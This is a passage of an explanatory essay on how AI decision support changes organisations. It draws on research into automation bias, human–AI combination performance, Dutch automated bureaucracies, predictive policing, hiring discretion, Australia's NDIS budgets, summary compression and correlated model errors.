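These experiments used invented cases or exam questions, and the planted errors were far more common than an organisation would tolerate in a real tool. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but staff might also be worse at catching them. In a trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing those notes from the notes of doctors who had worked without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but notes can look alike on average even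 if a few doctors accepted the chatbot's mistakes.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Other research tests whether a person with AI advice decides better than the person or the AI alone. The benchmark study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

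People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone (g = −0.54). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46).

In one of the experiments, for example, people alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the advice.

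Participants in the hotel study would have scored 73% if they had copied the AI every time. They scored four points lower because, on balance, they rejected good advice, so this was not a case of automation bias. A manager therefore cannot tell from a poor result by staff and AI together whether staff follow the system too much or too little, and these two problems need opposite remedies.

The research has grown quickly since then. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and continually updated successor to the 2024 work, finds that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, the combination does worse by 0.35, based on 171 results. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so this does not show that combinations have become worse. More than nine in ten of the results compare people with AI only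 to people without it, so they cannot show whether the person added anything.

An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two working together, so doctors who oversee it may make care worse.

For organisations, this conclusion has two limits. First, the studies measure performance on a set task, while a lender may keep an officer in the process for other reasons, such as hearing the applicant's side or explaining a refusal. Second, the evidence is strong only against the usual arrangement, in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. More than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined worked this way. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their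 average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be chance.

### Conditions the organisation sets

The usual term for this, "over-reliance", implies that the cause lies with the user. Alberdi (2009) objects that the term can lead organisations to the wrong remedy, because their preferred responses, training and changes of procedure, do not address every cause. Employers control several of the causes.

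One reason people follow a system's advice is that checking it takes effort. The harder it is to verify a system's output independently, the more people defer to it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If the florist's hospital letter appears on the same screen as his score, the officer will probably read it. If it is on page 47 of the accounts, she may not, especially if the lender has doubled the number of files she must close that day. The point about workload is an inference from the effort checking takes, since none of the experiments described here varied workload at random.

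In the 2025 trial on managing patients, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those who did not, and Cusacovich and colleagues found that consultations with the assistant lasted 10.7% longer. An organisation that buys such a tool to shorten each case may cut the time staff spend weighing the advice. If it does, it should not expect the accuracy that the trials found.

When overriding a system takes effort, people can also stop checking its advice. Under the lender's default arrangement, an officer who already knows she won't spend twenty minutes justifying an approval has no reason to look for the hospital letter. The rule first made her follow the system's advice and then led her to stop checking it, so a researcher who tested her would find ordinary automation bias.

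A lender finds out when an applicant it approved defaults, but not when one it rejected would have repaid. This feedback can teach loan officers to defer to the software even when they were right to override it. If an officer approves 50 applicants against the software's advice, each with a 12% chance of default, about six will default. Her experience will suggest that only overriding the software leads to mistakes. Few researchers have studied what better feedback could achieve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled to see how much opportunity they gave participants to learn, and whether telling participants how their decisions turned out helps.

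An organisation also chooses what staff see alongside the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Each case came with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

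Both groups received the same recommendations, so the gain came from the display around them. The trial cannot show which of the cues helped, because the physicians saw them together. The ratings were averages from three other language models, so if all three made the same mistake, the display would have shown a green light beside it.

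## Procedures: where discretion goes

The physicians in the traffic-light trial scored higher because someone else had decided what their screens would show. People who design a tool for an organisation make many such choices, including which facts a form collects, how to count an irregular income, and which cases go to a person. Each choice applies to every case, and together they can settle questions that case officers used to decide case by case. Discretion then moves from the officers to the designers, even though the officers still sign the decisions.

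The best-known account of this shift is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis. They studied what happened to "street-level bureaucrats" when computers arrived. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used that term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued in 1980 that these employees in effect make policy, because the routines they adopt to cope with their workload determine what people actually receive. The computers in Bovens and Zouridis's cases followed fixed rules written by people and did not use machine learning.

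### Dutch student grants

Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department once decided case by case whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. They knew most of their students, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing or checked their progress with the dean. If a student's parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. This closeness also left room for prejudice and whim. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

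The first computers, introduced in the mid-1960s, stored student records and printed the officers' decisions. Over time, computers took over more of the assessment. By the early 1980s, an officer was still formally responsible for assessing the application, but she could do little more than accept or reject the decision that the computer proposed.

In 1986, a new Student Finance Act specified the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officers. They typed in what students had written, and the computer decided on the application and printed the letter. A person assessed the case only if the student formally objected. About ten years later the agency reorganised again, partly because students complained about the service and employees felt the work was like a conveyor belt. Students increasingly entered their own data, so the agency also needed fewer form processors. The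 remaining work was mostly building and linking systems, running a help desk and dealing with objections.

Politicians and senior officials approved the rule changes and the spending on computers along the way, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, nobody ever explicitly debated whether the transformation as a whole was desirable.

### How automating one step changes the others

Standardisation worked backwards through the procedure. To print letters from a template, the department needed fixed categories of decision. Those categories let it assess more and more cases by a standard method. The method required the same facts every time, so the department could then standardise the form on which it collected them. Facts about a student that had no box on the form no longer affected the decision.

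The same thing could happen at the small-business lender. Suppose the lender buys software that drafts the officer's memo to her supervisor. The memo includes a recommendation and a reason that she picks from a menu of ten. Supervisors get used to the layout and send back memos that don't follow it. The credit-policy team starts counting the reasons each quarter, so it asks officers to stop writing reasons of their own. Officers then learn to ask applicants the questions that lead to an item on the menu.

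The recommendation has become a standard step because the memo, the supervisor and the quarterly count all depend on it. The baker's officer can record the roadworks as "temporary closure" only if the menu includes that option. Otherwise the officer has to choose "other", which supervisors have come to regard as a weak excuse. Whoever wrote the menu now has some of the discretion the officer used to have in deciding what to put in the memo.

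Computers were not the only cause of the change in the Netherlands. The grants also became available to more students, and a department with many more applicants would have needed standard methods anyway. Bovens and Zouridis describe a loop in which computers increase the pressure to centralise work and write detailed rules, which then make the next computer system easier to build. Their histories make this plausible but cannot show how much of the change would have happened without computers.

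In their other case, Dutch traffic fines, legislators removed much of the discretion themselves. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. In 1990, the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. Cameras now recorded most speeding, and a central agency sent out fixed fines. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

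### Three types of bureaucracy

Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three types of agency by what the computer does and who matters most in the organisation.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Stores data | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
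| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for staff who apply them |

They made this claim only about large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. An agency is more likely to become system-level if its rules have an if/then structure, such as "if the parents earn less than this amount, pay that grant". A law that tells officials to weigh several competing interests is much harder to turn into a program. The agency also needs many similar cases, a centralised organisation, and lawyers and system designers backed by managers intent on efficiency.

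In the Netherlands, computers made 77% of decisions on child benefit applications in 2014, and they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). Officials handle the rest, but the systems largely select which cases those are. For example, they send officials tax returns that match their fraud-risk rules, and benefit applications from parents whose child was born abroad, because the data are missing or the law is too complicated to program.

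The research that Zouridis and colleagues review also casts doubt on whether discretion moves as completely as the typology suggests. Dutch inspectors found strategic ways to protect their freedom of judgement after their agencies introduced new technology. Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that operational staff had kept room for interpretation and that computers had merely concealed it. Staff who enter data into a system can still influence the result by how they describe a case. An officer who wants to help the florist might enter his two bad months as "medical leave" rather than "fall in takings". Her manager would find this harder to notice than an open override with written reasons.

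### What the designers decide

Laws contain vague terms, which someone must define exactly before a program can apply them. For example, if a grant depends on whether a student lives with her parents, somebody has to decide whether a student who goes home every weekend counts as living with them. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system translated the rules on travel expenses into code in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

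Bovens and Zouridis also saw great advantages in the change. For example, a program's decisions are not influenced by seeing who has come by car. They cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that decisions were legally much sounder when an expert system (a program that applies rules written by specialists) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspected that the half-automated, screen-level agency might be the worst of the three types. This is a serious warning for AI decision support, which is also half-automated, but it rests on a single study of older technology.

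Full automation makes decisions rigid, because a program treats people with the same data alike even when their circumstances differ in ways the data don't capture. To limit the harm, Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses that let people point out special circumstances or a plainly unjust result. They also wanted parliament to review how designers translate laws into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens could check and challenge them.

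An agency can publish its decision rules only if it can identify them. Zouridis and colleagues report that the content of the decision rules for child benefit and income tax was virtually untraceable. Programmers had added to the software for so many years that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process.

New rules may also start with people who have no formal power to make them. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines housed a small group of developers in a separate building, where they worked on their own ideas for improving the system. The developers needed managers' approval, but managers can choose only among the proposals that reach them. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the developers in fact steered much of the work. They also found too little research on how well ministers and managers understand what they approve.

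### What changes when software learns from data

Zouridis and colleagues describe data analysts who search tax records for patterns that suggest fraud, but they explicitly exclude artificial intelligence from their analysis. Their account can still help identify what is different about a learning system.

With fixed rules, a designer writes down the condition for a grant, and a lawyer can compare it with the law. With machine learning, designers choose what the system should predict, which past cases it learns from, and what score triggers which action, but nobody writes down how much each fact should count. These choices can matter as much as a written rule. At the lender, a model could be built to predict defaults or to predict missed payment dates. Suppose a seaside café pays late every February but always repays in full. The first model would rate it as safe, and the second would rate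 it as risky. An officer who saw only the score could not tell that someone had chosen what the model predicts.

A model trained on past decisions can also preserve the discretion of people who left long ago. If the Dutch department had trained a model on its old grant decisions, the model might have learned to give girls less money, even though no designer would have dared to write such a rule.

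Machine learning also weakens one of the conditions that Bovens and Zouridis set. Designers no longer need a law with an if/then structure, because the system can derive a pattern from examples. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) argue in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* that earlier information technology improved the "machine bureaucracy", which runs on standard routines, whereas algorithms automate the "professional bureaucracy", which relies on the judgement of trained staff. If they are right, discretion could move to designers in fields that the 2002 account left out.

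Language models could have the opposite effect on the first steps of a procedure. The Dutch department had to standardise its forms because its computers could not read a shopkeeper's letter about his income. A language model can read such a letter, so an organisation could let applicants explain their situation in their own words and still automate later steps. It is not yet clear whether organisations will do this or keep the old forms and add a summary.

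### Crime prediction in Berlin and Amsterdam

In *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) compared the police in Berlin and Amsterdam to test whether technology alone determines where discretion goes. If it did, similar tools should have similar effects in different organisations. Both forces used software that combined police records with other data to predict where crime was more likely. The researchers drew on policy documents and interviews with staff at different levels. Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises the comparison in detail.

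Berlin's system, KrimPro, divided the city into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres wide, and calculated a daily burglary risk for each. A square labelled high-risk kept that label for three days. Local police departments received the results as colour-coded maps in PDF files. Staff had no training in the system and regarded it as a black box, yet they felt strong pressure to follow its advice, and their superiors monitored whether they did.

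Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) also coloured a map by risk, but intelligence specialists could choose which types of crime it displayed. They combined the results with their own knowledge to write weekly advice and prepare daily briefings for officers on the street. The force insisted that they use the system but did not monitor whether they followed it. Most interviewees found it helpful, though a few specialists thought it added nothing.

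Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage" and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague". They attribute the difference to the two forces' administrative cultures rather than to the technology. Each force fitted the software into its existing way of working, so the software strengthened hierarchical control in Berlin and professional judgement in Amsterdam.

The comparison covers only two police forces, and their tools were not identical. A specialist who can adjust a map has more to decide than an officer who receives a finished PDF, so some of the difference may come from the software's design. But the police also chose how to distribute the maps, whom to train and whether to check for compliance, and the prediction method did not dictate those choices. In Amsterdam, it was mainly the intelligence specialists who could use their judgement, and most of the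 force never saw the system, so the comparison shows less about how much freedom patrol officers had in either city.

It counts against the simple idea that a predictive tool always takes discretion away from the staff who use it, but it does not refute Bovens and Zouridis, who excluded policing from their claim. Neither arrangement was permanent. After an evaluation, the Dutch police decided to phase out CAS from 1 December 2025, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*.

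### When less discretion gives better results

An organisation has good reason to preserve its employees' discretion if they have information the software lacks. But employees may also override the software because they are prejudiced or overestimate their own judgement. The best test of which is more common comes from recruitment.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of applicants' skills, personality and responses to job scenarios. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers related to their later performance. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

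The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed. Training took weeks, yet half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations with and without it. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

They then counted how often recruiters went against the ratings. Suppose a recruiter has five green and five yellow applicants for four jobs, and hires three greens and one yellow. Two greens have lost out to the yellow applicant, which counts as two exceptions. If she had hired four yellows and no greens, there would have been 4 × 5 = 20 exceptions, the most possible with these applicants. Her exception rate is 2/20, or 10%. The average across the firms was 22%.

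Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who stayed for less time. Among 445 recruiters, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) went with stays about 6% shorter, even after adjustment for location and applicant quality. If recruiters had made exceptions only because they had spotted something the test had missed, more exceptions should have gone with longer stays.

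Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants had turned the job down. They therefore also checked applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but who got a job at the same place in a later month. Among these applicants, greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows roughly 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but this estimate was imprecise. Recruiters did not seem to be giving up longer stays to get better workers, since more exceptions did not bring higher output per hour in the firms that measured it.

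These results strongly support limiting exceptions by recruiters who make many of them, but give weaker support for banning exceptions, which none of the 15 firms tried. An occasional exception may rest on real knowledge, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that tighter limits could demoralise good managers. They also caution that judgement may be more useful in skilled work, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed merits that didn't show up in CVs or other measurements. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

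The lender could run a similar check before it limits its officers' discretion. Suppose officers override the score to approve 500 applicants whose predicted risk of default is 12%. If the score is accurate for such applicants in general, about 60 should default. If only 30 do, the officers have probably noticed details like the florist's hospital letter, and the lender would lose money by stopping them. If 60 or more default, the overrides have added nothing.

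### A computed budget for disability support in Australia

Australia is planning to limit staff discretion in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which supports about 750,000 people. Staff already use computer tools that draft and cost a support plan, but they can amend the draft before it is final. Under the new method, an assessor holds a structured conversation with the participant and records the answers using a standard instrument called I-CAN. The agency that runs the scheme then calculates a budget from the assessment, and an official called a delegate approves the plan.

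Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported on an internal briefing in which managers explained the change to several hundred staff. One employee asked who would decide the funding. A director replied that the computed budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind it or request a replacement, but could not alter the amount. The agency denied that the system was automated, saying that trained assessors would carry out the assessments. It expected the method to reduce human error and make plans more consistent.

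The new method is not yet in use. After a public consultation, the government postponed the start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027, according to the Australian Department of Health. The department's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes a calculation that follows set rules, so this is not evidence about machine learning. For example, the agency would use quotes for complex home modifications, and would multiply hours of support by their cost for help at home. The department was still testing the calculations and had not published their details, so the final rules may differ from what staff heard in 2025.

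The paper states that a delegate will review each budget before approving a plan, and NDIS's *a new way of planning* promises that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" will always approve plans. Neither statement makes clear whether these people can change a figure they think is wrong. Barrett argues in *AI in the NDIS*, a newsletter article about the disability sector, that the agency has still not given a clear public answer.

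If the rule stays as the director described it, the Dutch studies suggest that the remaining discretion would lie with the people who write the budget rules and with assessors. The rule writers would decide how much funding a given level of need receives. Assessors would keep some influence through how they record a participant's answers, because a delegate who thinks an amount is too low could only ask for another assessment and hope that different answers produce a different figure.

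In the year to June 2025, participants brought 7,132 new appeals about the scheme's existing plans to a tribunal, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of these cases. Supporters of the new method could take this as a sign that staff discretion produces too many poor decisions, but opponents could reply that people's needs vary too much for a first calculation to be final. Only people unhappy with a decision appeal, so the figure cannot show how often staff get plans right.

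## Information flows: what decision-makers get to see

Under Australia's planned method, the official who approves a disability budget works from an assessor's record of a conversation that the official did not take part in. This is a case of uncertainty absorption, which James March and Herbert Simon described in their 1958 book *Organizations*. In their example, an analyst turns completed questionnaires into a few statistical tables, and colleagues see only the tables.

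*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes March and Simon on what happens when people receive only a conclusion. They can check whether it contradicts itself or other reports, but otherwise they must accept it more or less as it stands. If they interpret it at all, they have to rely on how much they trust the source and what they know about its biases. Whoever draws the conclusion therefore gains influence over everyone who receives nothing else, regardless of formal rank.

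Research from before the current AI tools fits this account. Who supplies the facts matters more when nobody else can check them. *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making*, which examined influence on administrative and technical decisions, found that people who brought in information from outside had more influence when the task was more uncertain.

At the small-business lender, the supervisor who refused the baker had only a ratio and one sentence about roadworks to go on, but he knew the officer who wrote the memo. If she tended to believe whatever applicants told her on the telephone, he could allow for that. Machine learning can weaken this check. Hansen and Borch drew on interviews with 182 people in finance, 45 of whom applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk management. They argue that the models reduce uncertainty about the market but create uncertainty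 about the model, because even specialists cannot fully explain how some models, particularly neural networks, reach their predictions. A lender can partly make up for this by testing its software on thousands of old files, which would be impractical with an officer. But the supervisor learns about the software's biases only if somebody runs the tests and tells him the results.

### Sorting: which cases reach a person

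Software that sorts cases reduces each file to a score or a place in a queue. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) show that much depends on what happens after the sorting. They mapped a municipality's recruitment process before the municipality connected an AI tool to it.

For senior posts, recruiters and the hiring manager each scored the applicants' CVs on a four-point scale. They then met to agree a shortlist, and the hiring manager made the final choice after tests, interviews and reference checks. The scale was deliberately rough because the scorers also brought their own impressions to the meeting.

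The AI tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers with fixed rules and language models, and ranks the applicants. It ignores CVs by design. The municipality and the vendor together write a template that sets the questions and how much each answer counts. Brännström and colleagues modelled three ways to fit the tool into the process.

| Use of the tool | What the shortlisting meeting works from | Whom people assess |
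|---|---|---|
| Taking applications and checking basic requirements | Participants' own scores and impressions | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Replacing the first round of human scoring | The AI ranking and the score for each answer | The same applicants, already ranked |
| Ranking with a cut-off | There is no meeting | Only applicants above the cut-off |

Suppose 100 applicants meet the basic requirements, and software ranks them and passes the top 15 to the hiring manager. She can interview all 15, disagree with their order and reject the one ranked first. But she cannot appoint the person ranked 16th, whom no human has assessed, and she cannot tell from the 15 files she receives whether that applicant would have been her first choice.

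The ranking can also shape the choice when there is no cut-off. If the people at a meeting use the ranking instead of their own scores, they can still shortlist anyone, but none of them has formed an independent view beforehand. They can accept the order without effort, but to change it they have to go through each applicant's answers. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage automation bias, though they modelled the arrangements and did not observe hiring decisions under them. No experiment is needed to confirm that the cut-off limits the manager, because that follows from the design.

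They also found that recruiters could not always tell where a score came from. The vendor sent a minority of applicants' answers to human evaluators, but the results did not show which ones. The software scored each answer separately, while the evaluators took earlier answers into account, so two identical totals could mean different things. March and Simon thought that people who receive a conclusion could at least judge its source, but these recruiters did not know whether the source was a person or a program. After the assessment, the municipality required the vendor to disclose the source. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment.

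### Option-setting: what the software will recommend

A manager may ask a language model what to do about a problem rather than have it sort cases. The model's answer then sets the options she considers, or at least the one she considers first. Park argues that the vendor has already limited these answers through alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park calls the range of recommendations the model can still give the "behavioural feasible set".

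Formally, the set contains every pattern of recommendations within a certain distance of the model's default. Suppose a model chooses between two options and, under neutral wording, recommends the first with probability p. The distance to an even split, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

½ ln(½ ÷ p) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − p)).

This comes to 0.51 if the model recommends the first option 90% of the time and 1.61 if it recommends it 99% of the time, so a strong default is much harder to reverse than a moderate one. A customer cannot see how far the vendor's training lets the model's recommendations shift, so Park tested whether pressure from the business could push the rate below 50%.

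The experiment used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring it, or stop and find the source. One option in each pair fitted values that AI vendors publish, and the other served aims such as profit or efficiency. Park ran each dilemma 50 times with neutral wording, and another 50 times with each of three added pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the vendors' values under neutral wording chose them in fewer than half of the runs under an added pressure.

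| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the vendors' values by default | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two commercial models never reversed in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty. They differed most over harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. A company that changes vendors may therefore get different advice on the same question without changing its own policy.

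In another test, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training mainly changed which group the model favoured, since its average weights were almost as far from equal as before. A manager who reads one ranked list of cost cuts has no way to notice that change.

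These experiments are evidence that training changes what a model recommends, but not that it makes options disappear from view. The prompts always listed both options, so Park did not test whether a model omits some when it writes the list itself. The untrained Llama was also close to indifferent. Even in the dilemmas where it favoured the vendors' values, it chose them in only 58% of runs, so a small shift was enough to change which values it usually chose. Part of the difference after training may also arise because the untrained model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

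Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but a test of three short, deliberately simple prompts cannot establish that. The commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small models from 2025. Some of this rigidity is also welcome, because many companies would prefer a tool that keeps recommending a halt when contamination is rising, even if shareholders are very nervous.

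### Compression: caveats that disappear on the way up

Condensing a file is the most familiar form of uncertainty absorption. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, offers a theory of how it can go wrong even when everyone does their job well. An analyst writes, with moderate confidence, that Option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. An AI system summarises the analysis, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and the executive reads that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Each step shortened the text reasonably, but together they removed the conditions.

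Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". It leaves what he calls a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and those the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. A document's length is a poor guide to either problem, because a one-page summary can keep every important condition while a long report can make the only important one hard to find.

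The loss can build up quickly over several steps. Suppose a doubt like the officer's about the baker's customers has an 80% chance of surviving each time someone shortens the file. After a summary, a memo and a briefing, it reaches the decision-maker only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the lender adds an AI summary before the officer's memo, and that summary also keeps 80% of doubts, the figure falls to 41%. If the AI summary instead replaces one of the existing steps and keeps 95% of doubts, the figure rises from 51% to 61%.

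These percentages are invented, and Hill has no data either. His paper offers a theory and proposes ways to test it. Researchers could trace successive drafts of a recommendation and mark where each condition weakens or disappears, or give executives the same analysis with and without its caveats. Hill says the idea would add little if the gap did not predict poorly supported decisions after researchers accounted for the quality of the analysis and whether people relied on it appropriately. He also says the problem is older than AI. AI may change how many summaries an organisation produces, how fast it produces them and how finished they look.

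### When everyone relies on the same source

An organisation can guard against a bad summary or score by asking several people. This works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each judge a case correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

If five reviewers judge each case independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five instead follow one model that is right 80% of the time, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases, that means 200 mistakes instead of about 58.

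Some of the benefit of independent review disappears even if only a few reviewers follow the model. If two of five reviewers follow it and the other three judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If three follow it, the model's answer always wins, so accuracy falls back to 80% however carefully the other two work.

A shared model can still be the better choice. If it is right 95% of the time, five people who copy it will be right slightly more often than the majority vote of independent reviewers. Human reviewers are also seldom fully independent, especially if they all read the same officer's memo. In the municipality, however, the first round of scoring produced separate opinions, and an AI ranking would replace them with a single one before the meeting began.

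The same arithmetic applies when one unit is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the lender's officers wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants, all of them appeal, and the appeals desk independently makes the same mistake 20% of the time. Only 4% of sound applicants then end up without a loan. If both units follow the same score, the figure stays at 20%, because the appeals desk repeats the officers' mistakes. Hill similarly predicts that a challenge based on separate evidence will help more than extra outputs that share the same premises, which would make asking the software again in different words a weak check.

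Applicants can meet the same error at other organisations that use the same score. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A lender that considers only its own losses may have no reason to avoid the score its competitors use.

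Using models from different vendors may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how far different language models make the same mistakes, and simulates a labour market in which firms screen CVs with the same model or with different ones. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring across employers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reviews more hopeful research, which finds that for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual people. An organisation could therefore give its appeals desk a different but equally accurate model, provided it first checks that the two disagree.

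### Learning only from accepted cases

Shared errors matter more when organisations are slow to discover them. A lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and this one-sided feedback can mislead the whole organisation as well as individual officers.

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it approves, so some errors in its software last longer than others. Suppose the software puts the risk of default for cafés at 5% when the true figure is 15%. The lender approves 400 cafés, 60 default instead of the expected 20, and the credit-policy team corrects the score. Now suppose the software predicts a 15% risk for garden centres when the true figure is 5%. With a cutoff at 10%, the lender refuses all 400 that apply. About 380 of them would have repaid, but the lender's reports will never show this because none of them received a loan.

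The lender therefore tends to correct errors that are too lenient but not those that are too strict. Retraining the software on the lender's own results does not solve this, because those results include no garden centres. The lender's figures may even look better as it refuses more people, since its default rate falls. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* (Levinthal and Newark, 2023) describes how early research on organisational learning sorted experience into success and failure, while later work treated it as far more open to interpretation. A low default rate, for example, may mean that the lender chooses well or that it turns away too many sound businesses.

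How the lender uses the score affects how much it can learn. If the score is optional, some officers will approve garden centres anyway, and those loans will show whether the software was right, though imperfectly, because officers pick the applicants who look most promising. With an automatic filter, the lender has no such loans. In a study of hiring at 15 service firms, researchers could check some of the recruiters' rejections only because the firms had later hired applicants they had first passed over.

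A lender can also get the missing information by approving some of the refused applicants at random. Among 200 refused garden centres approved this way, it would expect 30 defaults if the software's 15% estimate was right and only 10 if the true risk was 5%, a difference too large to put down to chance. But it would knowingly be making some loans that its own scores indicate are too risky. A public agency may find this harder to justify, since it would be choosing at random which applicants received a benefit.

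### When AI brings more detail to the top

The comparison so far has been between AI and a decision-maker with good evidence, which many never had. The loan officer in the baker's case left out her main doubt, perhaps because she wanted the loan approved. Employees who summarise their own work have reasons to play down bad news, and a language model does not share those reasons. A model could also attach the relevant bank statements to the memo, or let the supervisor ask questions about the whole file instead of relying on what the officer chose to include. If that worked well, an organisation might need fewer people whose job is to pass reports upward.

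In some fields, nobody would examine the data if a machine did not summarise it. Hansen and Borch cite an estimate that the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, monitors about 50 billion market events a day. Human analysts could not read them all and report to their superiors, so a model that finds suspicious patterns lets decision-makers see things they would otherwise miss, even if nobody can fully explain how the model works.

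The municipality provides a small piece of evidence about ordinary office work. Its shortlisting meetings had left only rough scores and personal notes. Brännström and colleagues judged that these records would not have let the human resources manager establish how the municipality had reached a decision, or let someone handling an appeal check whether staff had followed the procedure. If the AI tool did the first scoring, it stored every applicant's answers and scores, which made both tasks partly possible.

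Other questions became harder to answer. The hiring manager could no longer fully determine which candidate to select, and the human resources manager could no longer trace where personal data went, because of the undisclosed human evaluators. These are the researchers' judgements about a model of the process, so they are weak evidence in either direction. The municipality also closed the original gap without AI, by introducing routines for recording informal decisions.

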